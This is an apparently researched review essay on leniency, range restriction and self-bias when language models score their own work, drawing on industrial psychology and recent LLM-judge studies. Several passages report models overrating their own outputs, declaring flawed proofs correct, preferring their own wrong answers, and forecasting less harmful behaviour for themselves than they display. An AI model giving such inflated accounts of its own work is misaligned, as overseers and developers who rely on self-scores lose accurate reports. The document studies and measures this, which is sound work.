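# Leniency and range restriction when language models grade their own outputs

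## Self-grading and the rating errors psychologists described

Self-grading means asking a language model for a numeric score on its own output, such as an answer, a piece of code or a proof. Software or people then use the score to decide whether to accept the output, send it back or train on it. The scores tend to be too high, to bunch on a few values and to follow numbers from earlier in the conversation. Industrial-organizational psychologists, who study people at work, described much the same faults a century ago in supervisors' ratings of their staff, and have been trying to measure and correct them ever since.

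A judge is a language model that scores text, whoever wrote it. Self-grading is the special case in which the judge and the author are the same model. Much of the evidence on rating errors comes from judges of other people's text, and it may not apply to self-grading. A reference score is an independent measure of quality, such as marks from trained human raters or the result of running code against tests.

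### From prompt to number

A program sends the model a prompt containing the task, the output and a scale, then extracts a number from the model's text reply. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, for example, told models to answer a question and then state their confidence as an integer from 0 (no confidence) to 100 (absolute certainty). Other prompts describe the steps of the scale. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, gave models a ten-point rubric for code patches: 1 or 2 for a patch that misses the problem or adds major errors, 5 or 6 for one that fixes the core problem but mishandles edge cases, and 9 or 10 for one that should pass every test.

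A model's score for its own work is generated text, not a direct measurement. The model produces it like the rest of the reply, by choosing likely continuations of everything already in the conversation. The wording of the scale and habits from training can affect the score. The placement of the request also matters. A model can write the score in the same reply as the work, in a later turn of the same conversation, or in a fresh context, meaning a new conversation that shows the work simply as text to grade.

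The methods for reading scores from a model's output are crude. The self-scoring method in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses a pattern match to find the word "Score" followed by a number, or a standalone digit. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to assess its own proofs in a fixed format with a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, and gave no reward when the format was wrong. Software sometimes has to correct the number as well. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models mark student essays (judging rather than self-grading) on scales from 0 to 200 in steps of 40. If a model wrote 100, the program recorded 80, because the nearest allowed scores were 80 and 120 and the program rounded midpoints down.

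Developers put self-scores to a handful of uses:

- **Stated confidence.** The number decides whether the model should abstain, whether it should try again, or how far a user should trust the answer.
- **Revision loops.** In the writing system of *RAVEL* (2026), an agent reviews its own draft on a scale of 1 to 10 and revises until the score reaches a threshold.
- **Approval.** A coding agent rates its own patch, or the risk of its own next action, and the rating helps decide whether the patch or action goes ahead.
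- **Selection.** The model writes several solutions, scores each one alone, and keeps the highest, which is the baseline method that Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, set out to improve.
- **Training signals.** The agents in *S3Gym* (2026) score their own steps, and those scores influence which stretches of behavior become training data.

All of these turn the score into a decision by comparing it with a threshold or with other scores. A one-point error can therefore matter a great deal or not at all, depending on where the threshold is or how close the competing scores are.

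### The names of the errors

Edward Thorndike named the first of these errors, halo, in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920). He described it as the tendency to think of a person as generally good or generally inferior and to let that impression determine the marks for separate qualities. As a result, scores on separate criteria agree more than the work warrants. For example, a language model grading a program might give it a higher security score because its layout is tidy.

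Some agreement between ratings of different qualities is real. Good programmers often write code that is both readable and correct, and McNeal (2019), in *The Effects of Rater Performance and Perspective on Rating Leniency*, calls this part "true halo" to distinguish it from the illusory part that the rater adds. There is an old argument about whether an overall impression only fills gaps where the rater has little information, or also changes judgments for which the rater had everything needed. Only an experiment can establish the second, stronger claim. A model that grades a short text has the whole text in its prompt, so missing information is a less plausible explanation for its errors than for those of a busy supervisor.

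The vocabulary for the other errors took about a decade to settle. *Rating the Ratings* (Saal, Downey and Lahey, 1980) traces it through the early literature. Kingsbury wrote in 1922 of high and low raters and of a "fear of making distinctions". Kneeland introduced the word "lenient" in 1929, and Ford added "severe" in 1931. An early textbook, *Procedures in employment psychology*, already listed the spread of ratings and the absence of halo among its tests of a rating method, but warned that a wider spread also brings larger gross errors in any single rating.

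A rater is lenient if its scores average higher than the reference scores across all the work it grades, and severe if they average lower. Leniency is separate from self-bias, which is the extra points a judge gives its own work over equally good work by others. A model that adds two points to every essay, including its own, is lenient but has no self-bias.

Range restriction means that a rater uses only part of the scale, so the scores differ less than the work does. Psychologists call it central tendency when scores cluster around the middle. When scores cluster at the top, so that better work can no longer score higher, it is called a ceiling effect. Textbooks had often treated central tendency and range restriction as synonyms, and Saal and colleagues asked researchers to stop. A rater who gives everyone 8 or 9 out of 10, for example, shows range restriction but not central tendency.

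Anchoring is the tendency of a number already seen to draw the next number given toward it. The concept comes from the psychology of judgment, where the usual citation is Tversky and Kahneman (1974), but the rating literature had already described similar errors. Stockford and Bissell reported in 1949 that two traits correlated more strongly when they were closer together on the rating form, which they called proximity error. First-impression error occurs when a judgment from an initial meeting biases later ratings. In both, something earlier or nearby influences the next score, though it need not be a number.

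### One name, several statistics

By the late 1970s researchers were using these terms for different calculations. Saal and colleagues reviewed more than 20 articles published in three leading journals between 1975 and 1977. They counted four ways of calculating halo, three of calculating leniency or severity, and four of calculating central tendency or range restriction. Researchers also interpreted some indices in more than one way. If raters disagreed about who was good and who was bad, one researcher could report the resulting statistic as halo and another could report it as poor agreement between raters.

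| Error | Usual statistics |
|---|---|
| Leniency or severity | Mean score minus the midpoint of the scale; differences between raters' means on the same work; skewness of the scores; mean score minus mean reference score |
| Range restriction | Standard deviation of the scores across outputs; kurtosis (how peaked the distribution is); whether outputs differ in average score by more than rater disagreement would produce |
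| Central tendency | Distance of the mean from the midpoint, read together with a small standard deviation |
| Halo | Correlations between criteria; number of factors behind those correlations; spread of one output's scores across criteria; rater-by-ratee interaction (a rater places one person's work unusually high or low across the criteria) |
| Anchoring | No classical index; in an experiment, the change in score when only the earlier number changes |

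The choice of statistic can reverse a conclusion drawn from the same ratings. In a study that Saal and colleagues summarize, police sergeants rated their subordinates on graphic rating scales and mixed standard scales. The mixed standard form did better on leniency when judged by mean ratings, but the graphic form did better when judged by skewness. On halo, the graphic form did better by the correlations between criteria, the mixed standard form did better by the spread of scores within each person, and a principal-component analysis showed no difference.

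Suppose, for example, that half the raters mark everyone high and the other half mark everyone low. The overall mean is near the midpoint, so the first statistic in the table shows no sign of leniency, but the second, which compares raters with each other, shows a strong sign of it. Saal and colleagues concluded that researchers should separately report the level of the ratings, their dispersion and the relations among criteria.

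When a model grades only its own work, there is only one rater, so researchers cannot compute statistics that compare raters until a second judge scores the same outputs. Until then, they can only compare the mean rating with the scale's midpoint and examine the shape of the distribution, which are the weakest forms of evidence in the table.

Psychologists also disagreed about whether leniency belongs to the rater or to the ratings. Guilford argued in 1954 that it was a stable characteristic of a person. Sunkavalli's data on model judges are mixed. In a smaller rerun with 11 of the 12 judges, rewording the rubric left their order from harshest to mildest mostly intact on Portuguese essays (a rank correlation of .89), but much less so on English ones (.56). All five model upgrades or changes of generation in the study shifted severity, by as much as 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. A leniency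 estimate therefore applies to the model version and prompt used to measure it, and may not hold for others.

### When high scores are not errors

Comparing the mean rating with the scale's midpoint to detect leniency assumes that average work deserves a midpoint rating. McNeal points out that this would be a disappointing result for any employer that spends money on hiring and training. Saal and colleagues give the example of weight lifters, whose ratings for strength should cluster near the top of the scale. They add that the rating form may also explain why the mean differs from the midpoint, because a scale with four negative labels and one positive label has a psychological midpoint well away from its numerical one.

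"Range restriction" has two meanings. It can mean that a rater uses little of the scale even though the work varies, or that the work itself varies little and the rater has scored it correctly. In the second case, for example, a model that solves nearly every problem in an arithmetic test should be highly confident nearly every time. The standard deviation of the scores is small in both cases.

Researchers who test self-grading can avoid this problem by making sure the work varies in quality. Khullar and colleagues drew their coding tasks from problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that wrong patches would be common enough to catch. Singh and colleagues measured how well a model picks its best solution on problems where its own attempts included both right and wrong ones, since any choice looks perfect when every attempt is right.

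A reference score can resolve the ambiguity. McNeal calls comparison with true performance the "gold standard" for detecting leniency, but concedes that true performance can only be estimated. Psychologists have estimated it from objective counts, from the ratings of experts who watch under ideal conditions, and from the average of several raters. Each method has an equivalent in AI research. Khullar and colleagues ran the official test suite on each patch. Sunkavalli used human essay marks from public practice platforms. Because there was no record of who the markers were, Sunkavalli treated the marks more as a zero point for the scale than as the truth. Shao and colleagues took a majority vote over many readings by a trained verifier, which is itself a language model.

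McNeal observes that where a good objective measure exists, nobody needs the subjective rating. This also applies to models. The clearest evidence about self-grading comes from code with tests and questions with known answers, where a developer could skip self-scores altogether. Self-scores would be most useful for essays, advice and research plans, but the reference for judging those is less objective. Ratings can also look well spread and still be wrong, so the absence of the classic errors doesn't establish agreement with the reference.

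### Five outputs

Suppose a model has written five outputs whose true quality, on a scale of 1 to 10, is 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9. An output needs a 7 to pass, so two of the five should pass. The table gives the scores under each of three distortions and then under a mixture of them.

| | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Ranking | Passes at 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 3, 5, 6, 7, 9 | 6 | 2.0 | – | 2 |
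| Constant shift (add 1) | 4, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 7 | 2.0 | Intact | 3 |
| Compression (halfway to 6) | 4.5, 5.5, 6, 6.5, 7.5 | 6 | 1.0 | Intact | 1 |
| Rounding to 3, 6 or 9 | 3, 6, 6, 6, 9 | 6 | 1.9 | Three-way tie | 1 |
| All three kinds together | 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 | 8 | 0.6 | Three-way tie | 5 |

The constant shift is pure leniency. It preserves the order of the outputs, so it doesn't harm a system that only picks the best of the five, but it lets an output that should score 6 through the gate. A larger shift pushes scores against the top of the scale. Adding 3 gives 6, 8, 9, 10 and 10, so the two best outputs tie and leniency causes a ceiling effect.

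Compression causes mistakes even though it doesn't change the mean or the order of the scores. The mistakes depend on the pass mark. With a pass mark of 7, a good output fails. With a pass mark of 4, the worst output passes, because its score has risen from 3 to 4.5. The smaller gaps also make the ranking less reliable. If scores vary by up to half a point either way between runs, adjacent outputs half a point apart can change places, while those a full point apart can at worst tie.

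Rounding is the error that the usual statistic, the standard deviation, misses. It drops only from 2.0 to 1.9, even though three of the ten pairs of outputs are now tied and can't be ranked. Counting the distinct scores would have revealed the problem. Rounding is also the hardest error to repair. Someone who knows the size of a shift can subtract it, and someone who knows the degree of compression can stretch the scores back out, but no arithmetic can recover the order of three outputs that all scored 6.

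The scores in the last row look mildly generous. All five outputs pass, including the one whose true quality is 3, yet the scores correlate with true quality at .95. Correlation does not measure shifts or compression in scores, so a study that reports only correlation can miss both leniency and range restriction.

Sunkavalli found this pattern in models that graded 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam. The models' correlations with the human marks were similar, between .47 and .56, but their average severity differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000. On a set of English essays, the models' severity varied by 15 to 33 percent of the score range, while two trained human raters differed by about 1 percent. When a pass mark was applied, the share of false fails reached 56 percent in the worst case. The models were often too harsh, so language model judges are not always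 lenient. Because students wrote the essays, these results don't show whether models are lenient towards their own work.

### How people rate themselves

Human self-rating is the natural comparison. Heidemeier and Moser (2009), in *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings*, combined 128 independent samples in which employees and their supervisors both rated the employees' work. The two sets of ratings correlated at .22 (115 samples, 37,752 people), so they shared about 5 percent of their variance. Correcting for measurement error raises the correlation to .34. In Western samples, employees also rated themselves about a third of a standard deviation higher than their supervisors did (d = 0.32; 89 samples, 35,417 people). If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average self-rating would be higher than roughly 63 percent of the supervisors' ratings.

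Supervisors' ratings are an unreliable reference. McNeal cites a 1996 meta-analysis in which two supervisors' ratings of the same person correlated at only .52. That is still well above .22, so the noise in supervisors' ratings is unlikely to explain the whole gap. People therefore inflate their own ratings modestly, but they and their supervisors disagree considerably about who is good. Subtracting a third of a standard deviation from every self-rating would correct the inflation but leave this larger problem. Comparisons with models need care because d divides by the spread of the scores, so a model whose scores are closer together will show a larger d for the same number of surplus points.

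People rate leniently partly because they have motives to do so. Supervisors may not want to cost an employee a raise, may expect their team's marks to reflect on them, or may dread the conversation that follows a low mark. There is decent evidence that such motives matter. Jawahar and Williams (1997), in *Where all the Children are Above Average*, pooled 22 studies with 57,775 people and found higher ratings when pay or promotion depended on them than when they were used for research or development. McNeal puts the difference at a third of a standard deviation, and also cites work in which raters were more lenient when they knew they would have to deliver the feedback face to face.

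None of this has an obvious counterpart in a model that grades its own code. It has no salary or career, and it won't have to work alongside the author. The closest equivalent to pay is reward during training, which the developer defines. Shao and colleagues gave their proof-writing model up to 0.76 for the quality of a proof and up to 0.24 for an accurate and well-founded assessment of it. Under that rule, a model that writes a worthless proof earns nothing if it gives the proof full marks, but can still earn 0.24 if it grades the proof as worthless.

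Before that training, the same group had noticed that a model asked to write and assess a proof in one go tended to declare the proof correct, even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. The model was offered no reward for a high grade, although earlier training may have rewarded confident answers and so given it something like a motive. Leniency of this kind does not need the social pressures that explain so much of the leniency in workplace ratings. Remedies that change what a human rater stands to gain or lose therefore probably do little when a developer merely prompts a finished model. Remedies that change the scale, the instructions or the calculations applied to the scores afterwards have a better chance.

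## Measuring how far models overrate their own work

If a model gives its own essays an average of 8 out of 10, the essays may be good, the model may give nearly everyone an 8, or it may grade others strictly and itself leniently. Any one of these, or a combination, could produce that average, so a high self-score alone does not show that the model overrates its work.

Two more measurements can separate the explanations. One is a reference score for the same essays. If trained raters give them a 6, the model has awarded 2 points too many. The other is the model's record on essays by other authors. If it scores those 1.5 points above the raters as well, then 1.5 of its 2 surplus points are leniency, and the remaining half point is self-bias. As a formula:

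self-bias = (judge's score − reference score, for its own work) − (judge's score − reference score, for others' work)

The split between self-bias and general leniency matters for choosing a remedy. Using another model as the judge removes self-bias, but the new judge may be more lenient than the old one. If a model grades only its own work against a fixed threshold, the full 2-point surplus affects the decision, whatever its source.

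Correlation with the reference scores can't supply the split, because leniency leaves it unchanged, as the essay judges tested by Sunkavalli showed.

### Peers in place of a reference

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so some researchers use ratings from other models as the reference. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) converted scores to rankings, then took the rank each model gave itself and subtracted the average rank the other models gave it. Ranking removes the effect of leniency, because raising every score by the same amount doesn't change the order.

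The three models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each wrote test sentences in languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara. All three translated the sentences into English, and the model that had written the test graded the translations. On average, each model ranked its own translations first. Gemini ranked itself 0.26 places higher than the other two models ranked it. The gap was 0.29 for GPT-4.1 and 0.55 for Claude.

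Some of that advantage came from the test rather than the grading, since a model may write sentences that it finds easy to translate. Under an independent translation metric, the models still did better on their own tests, by 0.12 of a rank for Gemini, 0.24 for GPT-4.1 and 0.09 for Claude. Most of GPT-4.1's advantage therefore seems to come from the sentences it wrote, and most of Claude's from the grading.

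This method can overstate a model's bias towards its own work because its peers are biased too. Suppose three equally good models each rank themselves first and tie the other two. Each model's own rank is 1 and its average rank from its peers is 2.5, a gap of 1.5. Without bias, its average rank would be 2, so it has moved itself up by only one place. The other half place comes from its peers ranking themselves above it.

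### A table of judges and authors

A larger group of models allows a better calculation. Every model grades every model's work, and the average scores go into a table with a row for each judge and a column for each author. In this invented example, the scores are percentages of answers that the judge passed:

| | Work by A | Work by B | Work by C | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 56 | 60 | 70 | 62 |
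| Judge B | 40 | 56 | 60 | 52 |
| Judge C | 30 | 40 | 56 | 42 |
| Author's average | 42 | 52 | 62 | 52 |

Model A gives its own work the lowest score in its row, but A is also the most lenient judge and the weakest author, so that score alone doesn't show whether A overrates its own work. The residual adjusts for both. It is A's score for itself, minus A's average as a judge and A's average as an author, plus the overall average, which would otherwise be subtracted twice: 56 − 62 − 42 + 52 = 4. A therefore passes its own work 4 points more often than expected from its general leniency and the general quality of its work. B and C also have residuals of 4.

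The numbers in the table include a 6-point bonus for each model's own work. The residual understates this bonus because the bonus also raises the averages that the calculation subtracts. With *n* models that all share the same bonus, the residual recovers (*n* − 1)/*n* of it, which here is two thirds, or 4 points. The shortfall shrinks as the number of models grows.

Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Composition, Not Conversation*, applied the method to eleven open-weight vision-language models with between 3 and 32 billion parameters. These models answer questions about images. They produced 158,400 conversations, and all eleven judged each one, giving 1.74 million verdicts. The judges used a reference answer to decide whether the final answer was right, instead of rating it, which ought to leave little room for favouritism.

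All eleven models favoured their own outputs, with an average residual of 2.6 percentage points, which corresponds to a shared bonus of about 2.9. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the weakest model, gained 12.9 points from grading itself, while Ministral-3-8B gained only 0.5. Without Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the average would have been about 1.6.

The differences in general leniency were much larger. The strictest judge passed 40.4 percent of all answers and the most lenient passed 72.0 percent, though both graded the same conversations with the same answer key. Average pass rates for the models that wrote the answers ranged from 33.4 to 62.9 percent, so changing the judge could move a model's score about as much as changing the model. The judges were unanimous on only 27.8 percent of a sample of 400 conversations. On that sample, a majority vote of the eleven judges agreed with humans 96.0 percent of the time, compared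 with 92.5 percent for the best single judge.

The table measures an author's quality only by the judges' average score, so any taste the judges share affects that measure. Eight of the eleven models in this study belong to the Qwen family. Any favour they show one another as judges raises their averages as authors and makes their self-bias look smaller. The subtraction also assumes that a lenient judge adds the same number of points to every author. The Rasch model, a more elaborate statistical treatment of raters, avoids this assumption.

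### Adding human ratings

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings to measure quality and a regression to separate it from the judges' habits. A regression finds the set of numbers that best predicts the judges' scores from known facts about each output. Theirs has this form:

judge's score = α + δ + β × reference score + γ × own + λ × family + η + ε

| Term | Meaning |
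|---|---|
| α | A starting level common to all scores |
| δ | The judge's general leniency or severity, a constant that it adds for every author |
| β | The slope: how much the judge's score rises when the reference score rises by one point |
| γ | Self-bias; "own" is 1 if the judge wrote the output and 0 otherwise |
| λ | Family bias; "family" is 1 if a different model from the judge's family wrote the output and 0 otherwise |
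| η | A constant for the criterion, since judges may be more generous on conciseness than on correctness |
| ε | Everything that the other terms leave unexplained |

Each judge has its own δ, β and γ. A slope below 1 means the judge's scores vary less than the reference scores, so the regression also accounts for range restriction. The family term is 0 for the judge's own outputs so that the regression doesn't count the same bias twice.

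Spiliopoulou and colleagues illustrate the idea with a simulated judge that has a slope of 0.8, a self-bias of 0.25 and no other terms. If another model's output has a quality of 0.5, the judge gives it 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. It gives its own output of the same quality 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65.

Without the reference scores, this judge can look fair or extremely unfair with the same self-bias of 0.25. Suppose its own outputs have an average quality of 0.3 and other models' outputs average 0.6. It gives its own work 0.49 and the others 0.48, which looks impartial. If its own outputs instead average 0.7 and the others 0.5, it gives scores of 0.81 and 0.40. Better work accounts for 0.16 of that 0.41 gap, but the whole gap could easily be mistaken for favouritism.

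For the real data, nine models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families responded to 596 prompts, mostly questions and texts to summarize. Three trained human raters scored each of the 5,364 outputs on six criteria: completeness, conciseness, logical robustness, logical correctness, helpfulness and faithfulness to the source. The average of their ratings served as the reference score. The nine models then judged all the outputs with the same rubric, explaining their reasoning before choosing a grade.

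GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own work higher scores than its quality explained. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no self-bias, and Llama 3 8B judged its own work more harshly than other models' work. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. The researchers collected the outputs and judgments in November 2024, and several generations have since replaced all nine models. The direction of each model's bias is therefore weak evidence about current models, but the method still applies.

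The self-bias was around 0.02 on a scale with a maximum of 1, but most of the average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0, and 0.02 is a fifth of that range. It is also about the size of the difference in score between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the choice of judge could decide which of them ranked higher.

Self-bias varied with the criterion and the task. GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own outputs most on logical correctness, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own most on faithfulness. Most models showed more self-bias on open questions than on summaries. Spiliopoulou and colleagues mention that the summarization datasets are older and so may have been in the models' training data, but they could not test whether this explains the difference.

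The main findings barely changed when the researchers added output length to the regression, allowed for a curved relationship between the two sets of scores, or used a model designed for ordered categories. When they replaced the human ratings with scores from models outside the family under study, they again found self-bias in the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Still, the human ratings are weak evidence for an effect as small as 0.02. All three raters gave the same score 81 percent of the time, but partly because most outputs deserved high marks. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged only 0.28.

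Noise in the reference flattens the estimated slope, so the regression underestimates how much scores rise with quality. Part of this error ends up in γ, the self-bias estimate. If the true slope is 0.8, noise halves the estimate to 0.4, and a judge's own outputs are really 0.2 better than the rest, the regression produces a self-bias of 0.08 where none exists. For a judge whose work is worse than average, the same error produces a negative self-bias. Llama 3 8B was one of the weakest models in the study, and its self-bias was most negative on faithfulness, which had one of the lowest alphas (0.15). Noise may therefore explain part of its apparent severity towards itself.

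Spiliopoulou and colleagues also used a loose threshold for statistical significance. With their 90 percent confidence intervals, about one of nine judges with no self-bias would appear to have some by chance.

### Questions with known answers

A program can check whether a maths answer is right or code passes its tests, which removes the noise of human opinion. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used such tasks to measure how often models are justified in preferring their own answers. Eleven open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families each compared its own answers with those of seven other models. The judge saw the two answers without labels and chose one or declared a tie, then repeated the comparison with the order reversed. Because the judge chose between answers rather than scoring them, general leniency could not affect the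 results.

The informative cases are those in which exactly one of the two answers is correct. Chen and colleagues analysed these cases for Qwen2.5-72B on maths problems. When the model preferred its own answer, that answer was correct 97 percent of the time. When its own answer was wrong, the model still preferred that answer 86 percent of the time.

The two figures are compatible because they have different denominators. Imagine 100 problems on which only one answer is correct. The judge's own answer is correct in 96 of them, and the judge votes for itself in 95 of those. It is wrong in the other 4 and votes for itself in 3 of them. So 95 of its 98 votes for itself, or 97 percent, are justified, but it also votes for itself in three quarters of the cases where it is wrong.

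Stronger models preferred their own answers more often overall, mostly because those answers were better. The correlation between a model's accuracy at a task and its rate of self-preference was between .77 and .82 on the three benchmarks. But stronger models also tended to prefer their own answers more often on the problems they got wrong, most clearly in maths and factual questions. A self-grading system has to catch these errors, so a good overall record of judging may be misleading.

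The 86 percent probably overestimates self-bias, however. A model that makes a mistake when solving a problem may repeat it when grading, and would then prefer the same wrong answer even if a different model had written it. Chen and colleagues did not test for this, so their figure combines self-bias with repeated mistakes. Their results with reasoning suggest that repeated mistakes are part of the cause. Models chose their own wrong answers less often when they wrote out their reasoning before the verdict, and least often when the judge was a version trained to reason at length.

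### Pairs of equal quality

If two answers are equally good, a preference between them can't reflect quality. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, looked for such pairs among the answers of 20 models to 100 general requests. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.25. Yang and colleagues treated two answers to the same request as equal if their average scores were no more than 0.25 apart. For example, two models both recommended cleaning a showerhead with a bag of vinegar, and their answers averaged 9.25 and 9.375.

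Each of the 20 models then chose between its own answer and an equally good one, once in each order. A vote counted only if the model picked its own answer both times. As a baseline, the same model chose between pairs of equally good answers by others, with one answer in each pair marked in advance as the target. Self-preference is the rate at which the model chose its own answer minus the rate at which it chose the target.

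| Judge | Chose itself | Chose the target | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +31 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +23 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −23 |

Eight models clearly favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three were close to neutral. On average, the 20 models favoured themselves by less than 2 points. Models that judged accurately were often biased too. Yang and colleagues gave each judge pairs in which one answer was at least 2.5 points better, and 13 models picked the better answer at least 80 percent of the time. Of these 13, six favoured themselves by more than 8 points and four favoured others by more than 8.

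Yang and colleagues' baseline corrects for judges whose choice depends on the order of the answers, but it doesn't remove general preferences for a style or for longer answers, although they say it does. Each baseline pair appears twice, with each answer as the target once, so the baseline rate is half the rate at which the judge makes the same choice in both orders. A judge that always picks the longer answer, and also writes the longest answers, would score 100 percent against a baseline of 50 percent. This is self-bias in the sense of extra credit for equally good work, but the judge could show it without recognizing its own writing. If other judges also preferred LongCat's answers, the cause would be a shared taste.

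The quality match is also rough. The two models that scored the answers differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the gap that Yang and colleagues allowed within a pair. Three human experts sorted 1,000 answers into groups of equal quality, and their groups agreed with the automatic method for 79.8 percent of pairs, which is respectable given that the researchers chose difficult cases. Matching errors tend to leave the model that is stronger overall with the better answer, which would make strong models look more biased towards themselves than they are, but such errors can't explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5, a strong model, voted against itself.

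The studies by Spiliopoulou, Chen and Yang all gave judges unlabelled text, so they don't measure self-attribution bias, a model's tendency to score the same output more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own.

### Forecasts about oneself and about AI in general

Another way to isolate the effect of asking a model about itself is to ask it the same question about others. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict how often they would behave in certain ways, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user pushes back. They also asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", and compared both forecasts with the model's measured behaviour. Because the models were forecasting behaviour rather than grading finished work, the results are only indirect evidence about self-grading.

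The study covered nine tests of behaviour and twelve model configurations, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. In six of the tests, a high rate meant harmful behaviour, and models predicted rates 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general, on a scale from 0 to 1. On a test of knowledge, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves. So the models favoured the more flattering answer, not simply lower numbers.

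Models' forecasts about themselves understated their harmful behaviour, by as much as 0.42 on a test of misuse under pressure. Asking about AI in general removed much of the error, which suggests that the models were wrong to expect better behaviour from themselves than from other AI agents. The models also showed no special knowledge of themselves. When they had only a description of the situation, their forecasts about AI in general correlated better with their own behaviour (.16) than their forecasts about themselves did (.04).

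Showing the models the exact test questions reduced the flattering shift from 0.15 to 0.09. The shift might be smaller still in grading, because a grader sees the finished work and so has more information than a forecaster. Blandfort and Pawar added the analysis of the shift after seeing their test results and call it descriptive.

### What the ends of the scale do

All of these calculations compare differences between scores, which the scale's upper limit can distort. Suppose a judge with no self-bias adds 1 point to every score on a scale that ends at 5. Its own outputs deserve a 3 and get a 4, a surplus of 1 point. Other models' outputs deserve a 4.5 and should get a 5.5, but they can only get a 5, a surplus of half a point. The formula at the start of this discussion then gives a self-bias of half a point, which comes entirely from the scale's limit.

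| Own work deserves | Others' work deserves | True self-bias | Own work gets | Others' work gets | Estimated self-bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 | 0 | 4 | 5 | +0.5 |
| 4.5 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 4 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5 | +1.0 |
| 4.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 5 | 4 | −0.5 |

With a lenient judge, the ceiling makes weak models look more biased towards themselves than they are, and strong models look less biased than they are. In the last row, a strong model that really favours itself looks too hard on itself. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the same ceiling applies to every additional score. Xu and colleagues chose languages with little training data for their translation study partly because all the models scored nearly perfectly on widely used languages, which made self-bias difficult to measure.

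Percentages have a similar problem. A judge that passes every correct answer and one in five wrong answers adds 14 points to the score of an author who is right 30 percent of the time, but only 8 points to one who is right 60 percent of the time, because the second author gives fewer wrong answers. The judge-by-author table is based on the assumption that these two numbers are equal. If Qwen2.5-VL-3B is a lenient judge as well as the weakest author, part of its 12.9-point gain would appear even without favouritism.

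Economists face the same difficulty with difference in differences, a method that subtracts the change in one group from the change in another. Lee and Lee (2025), in *Difference in Differences, Ratio in Ratios, and Ratio in Odds Ratios*, review its use with limited outcomes, such as counts or values cut off at a boundary. They call the simple subtraction problematic and recommend other models, including logit models, which work with odds, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A 10-point rise from 50 to 60 percent and a 3-point rise from 90 to 93 percent both multiply the odds by about 1.5.

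The choice can change the order of the results in the study by Yang and colleagues. DeepSeek-R1 chose itself 0.8 percent of the time against a baseline of 10.5 percent. Its difference of −9.7 points is less than half that of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it could not have fallen below −10.5. In odds, DeepSeek-R1 was the more extreme of the two. Its odds of choosing itself were about 7 percent of the baseline odds, compared with about 33 percent for Claude. (DeepSeek-R1 also did little better than chance at recognizing clearly superior answers, so neither figure means much as a measure of its bias.)

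Range restriction can also look like leniency. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) reports how judges rated answers that the researchers already knew to be correct or wrong, on a scale of 1 to 5. Judges without the answer key gave correct answers an average of 3.91 and wrong ones 2.32. If a correct answer deserves a 5 and a wrong one a 1, these judges rated correct answers 1.09 points too low and wrong ones 1.32 points too high. They would therefore seem lenient toward an author who is right less than about 55 percent of the time, and severe toward a better one. With the answer key, the averages moved to 4.90 and 1.60, which removed most of the error.

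Researchers can test whether a ceiling on scores is responsible for a result. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), a study of how earlier scores affect judges, measured how far the average score for each pair of model and task was from the top of a five-point scale. Scores fell more for pairs near the top, as expected from a ceiling effect. But they also fell by an average of 0.23 points for pairs away from the top, so the ceiling did not fully explain the drop. A study of self-bias could run a similar test by repeating its calculation on outputs whose scores have room to rise.

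### Why the sizes differ

Average self-bias is small in the studies that control for the quality of the work. It was about 0.02 on the scale used by Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2.6 percentage points for the vision-language models, and less than 2 points for the 20 models studied by Yang and colleagues. Judges often differ much more in general leniency, by up to 32 points among the vision-language models. A developer who replaces a self-grading model with an arbitrarily chosen judge may therefore introduce a larger error than the replacement removes.

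Self-preference varies widely between models, from −23 to +31 points in the study by Yang and colleagues, so an average from the literature is a poor guide to any particular model. Weak models may have more self-bias, as Qwen2.5-VL-3B appears to, but ceiling effects and range restriction would produce the same pattern.

The information available to the judge probably matters as well. The vision-language judges had an answer key, and most of them favoured themselves only slightly. The models that Blandfort and Pawar tested had no finished work to inspect, and they overrated themselves by 15 points on a comparable scale. Chen and colleagues found that more reasoning reduced errors in self-preference, but Yang and colleagues found that asking for an explanation before the verdict sometimes increased the bias slightly. These studies differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be conclusive.

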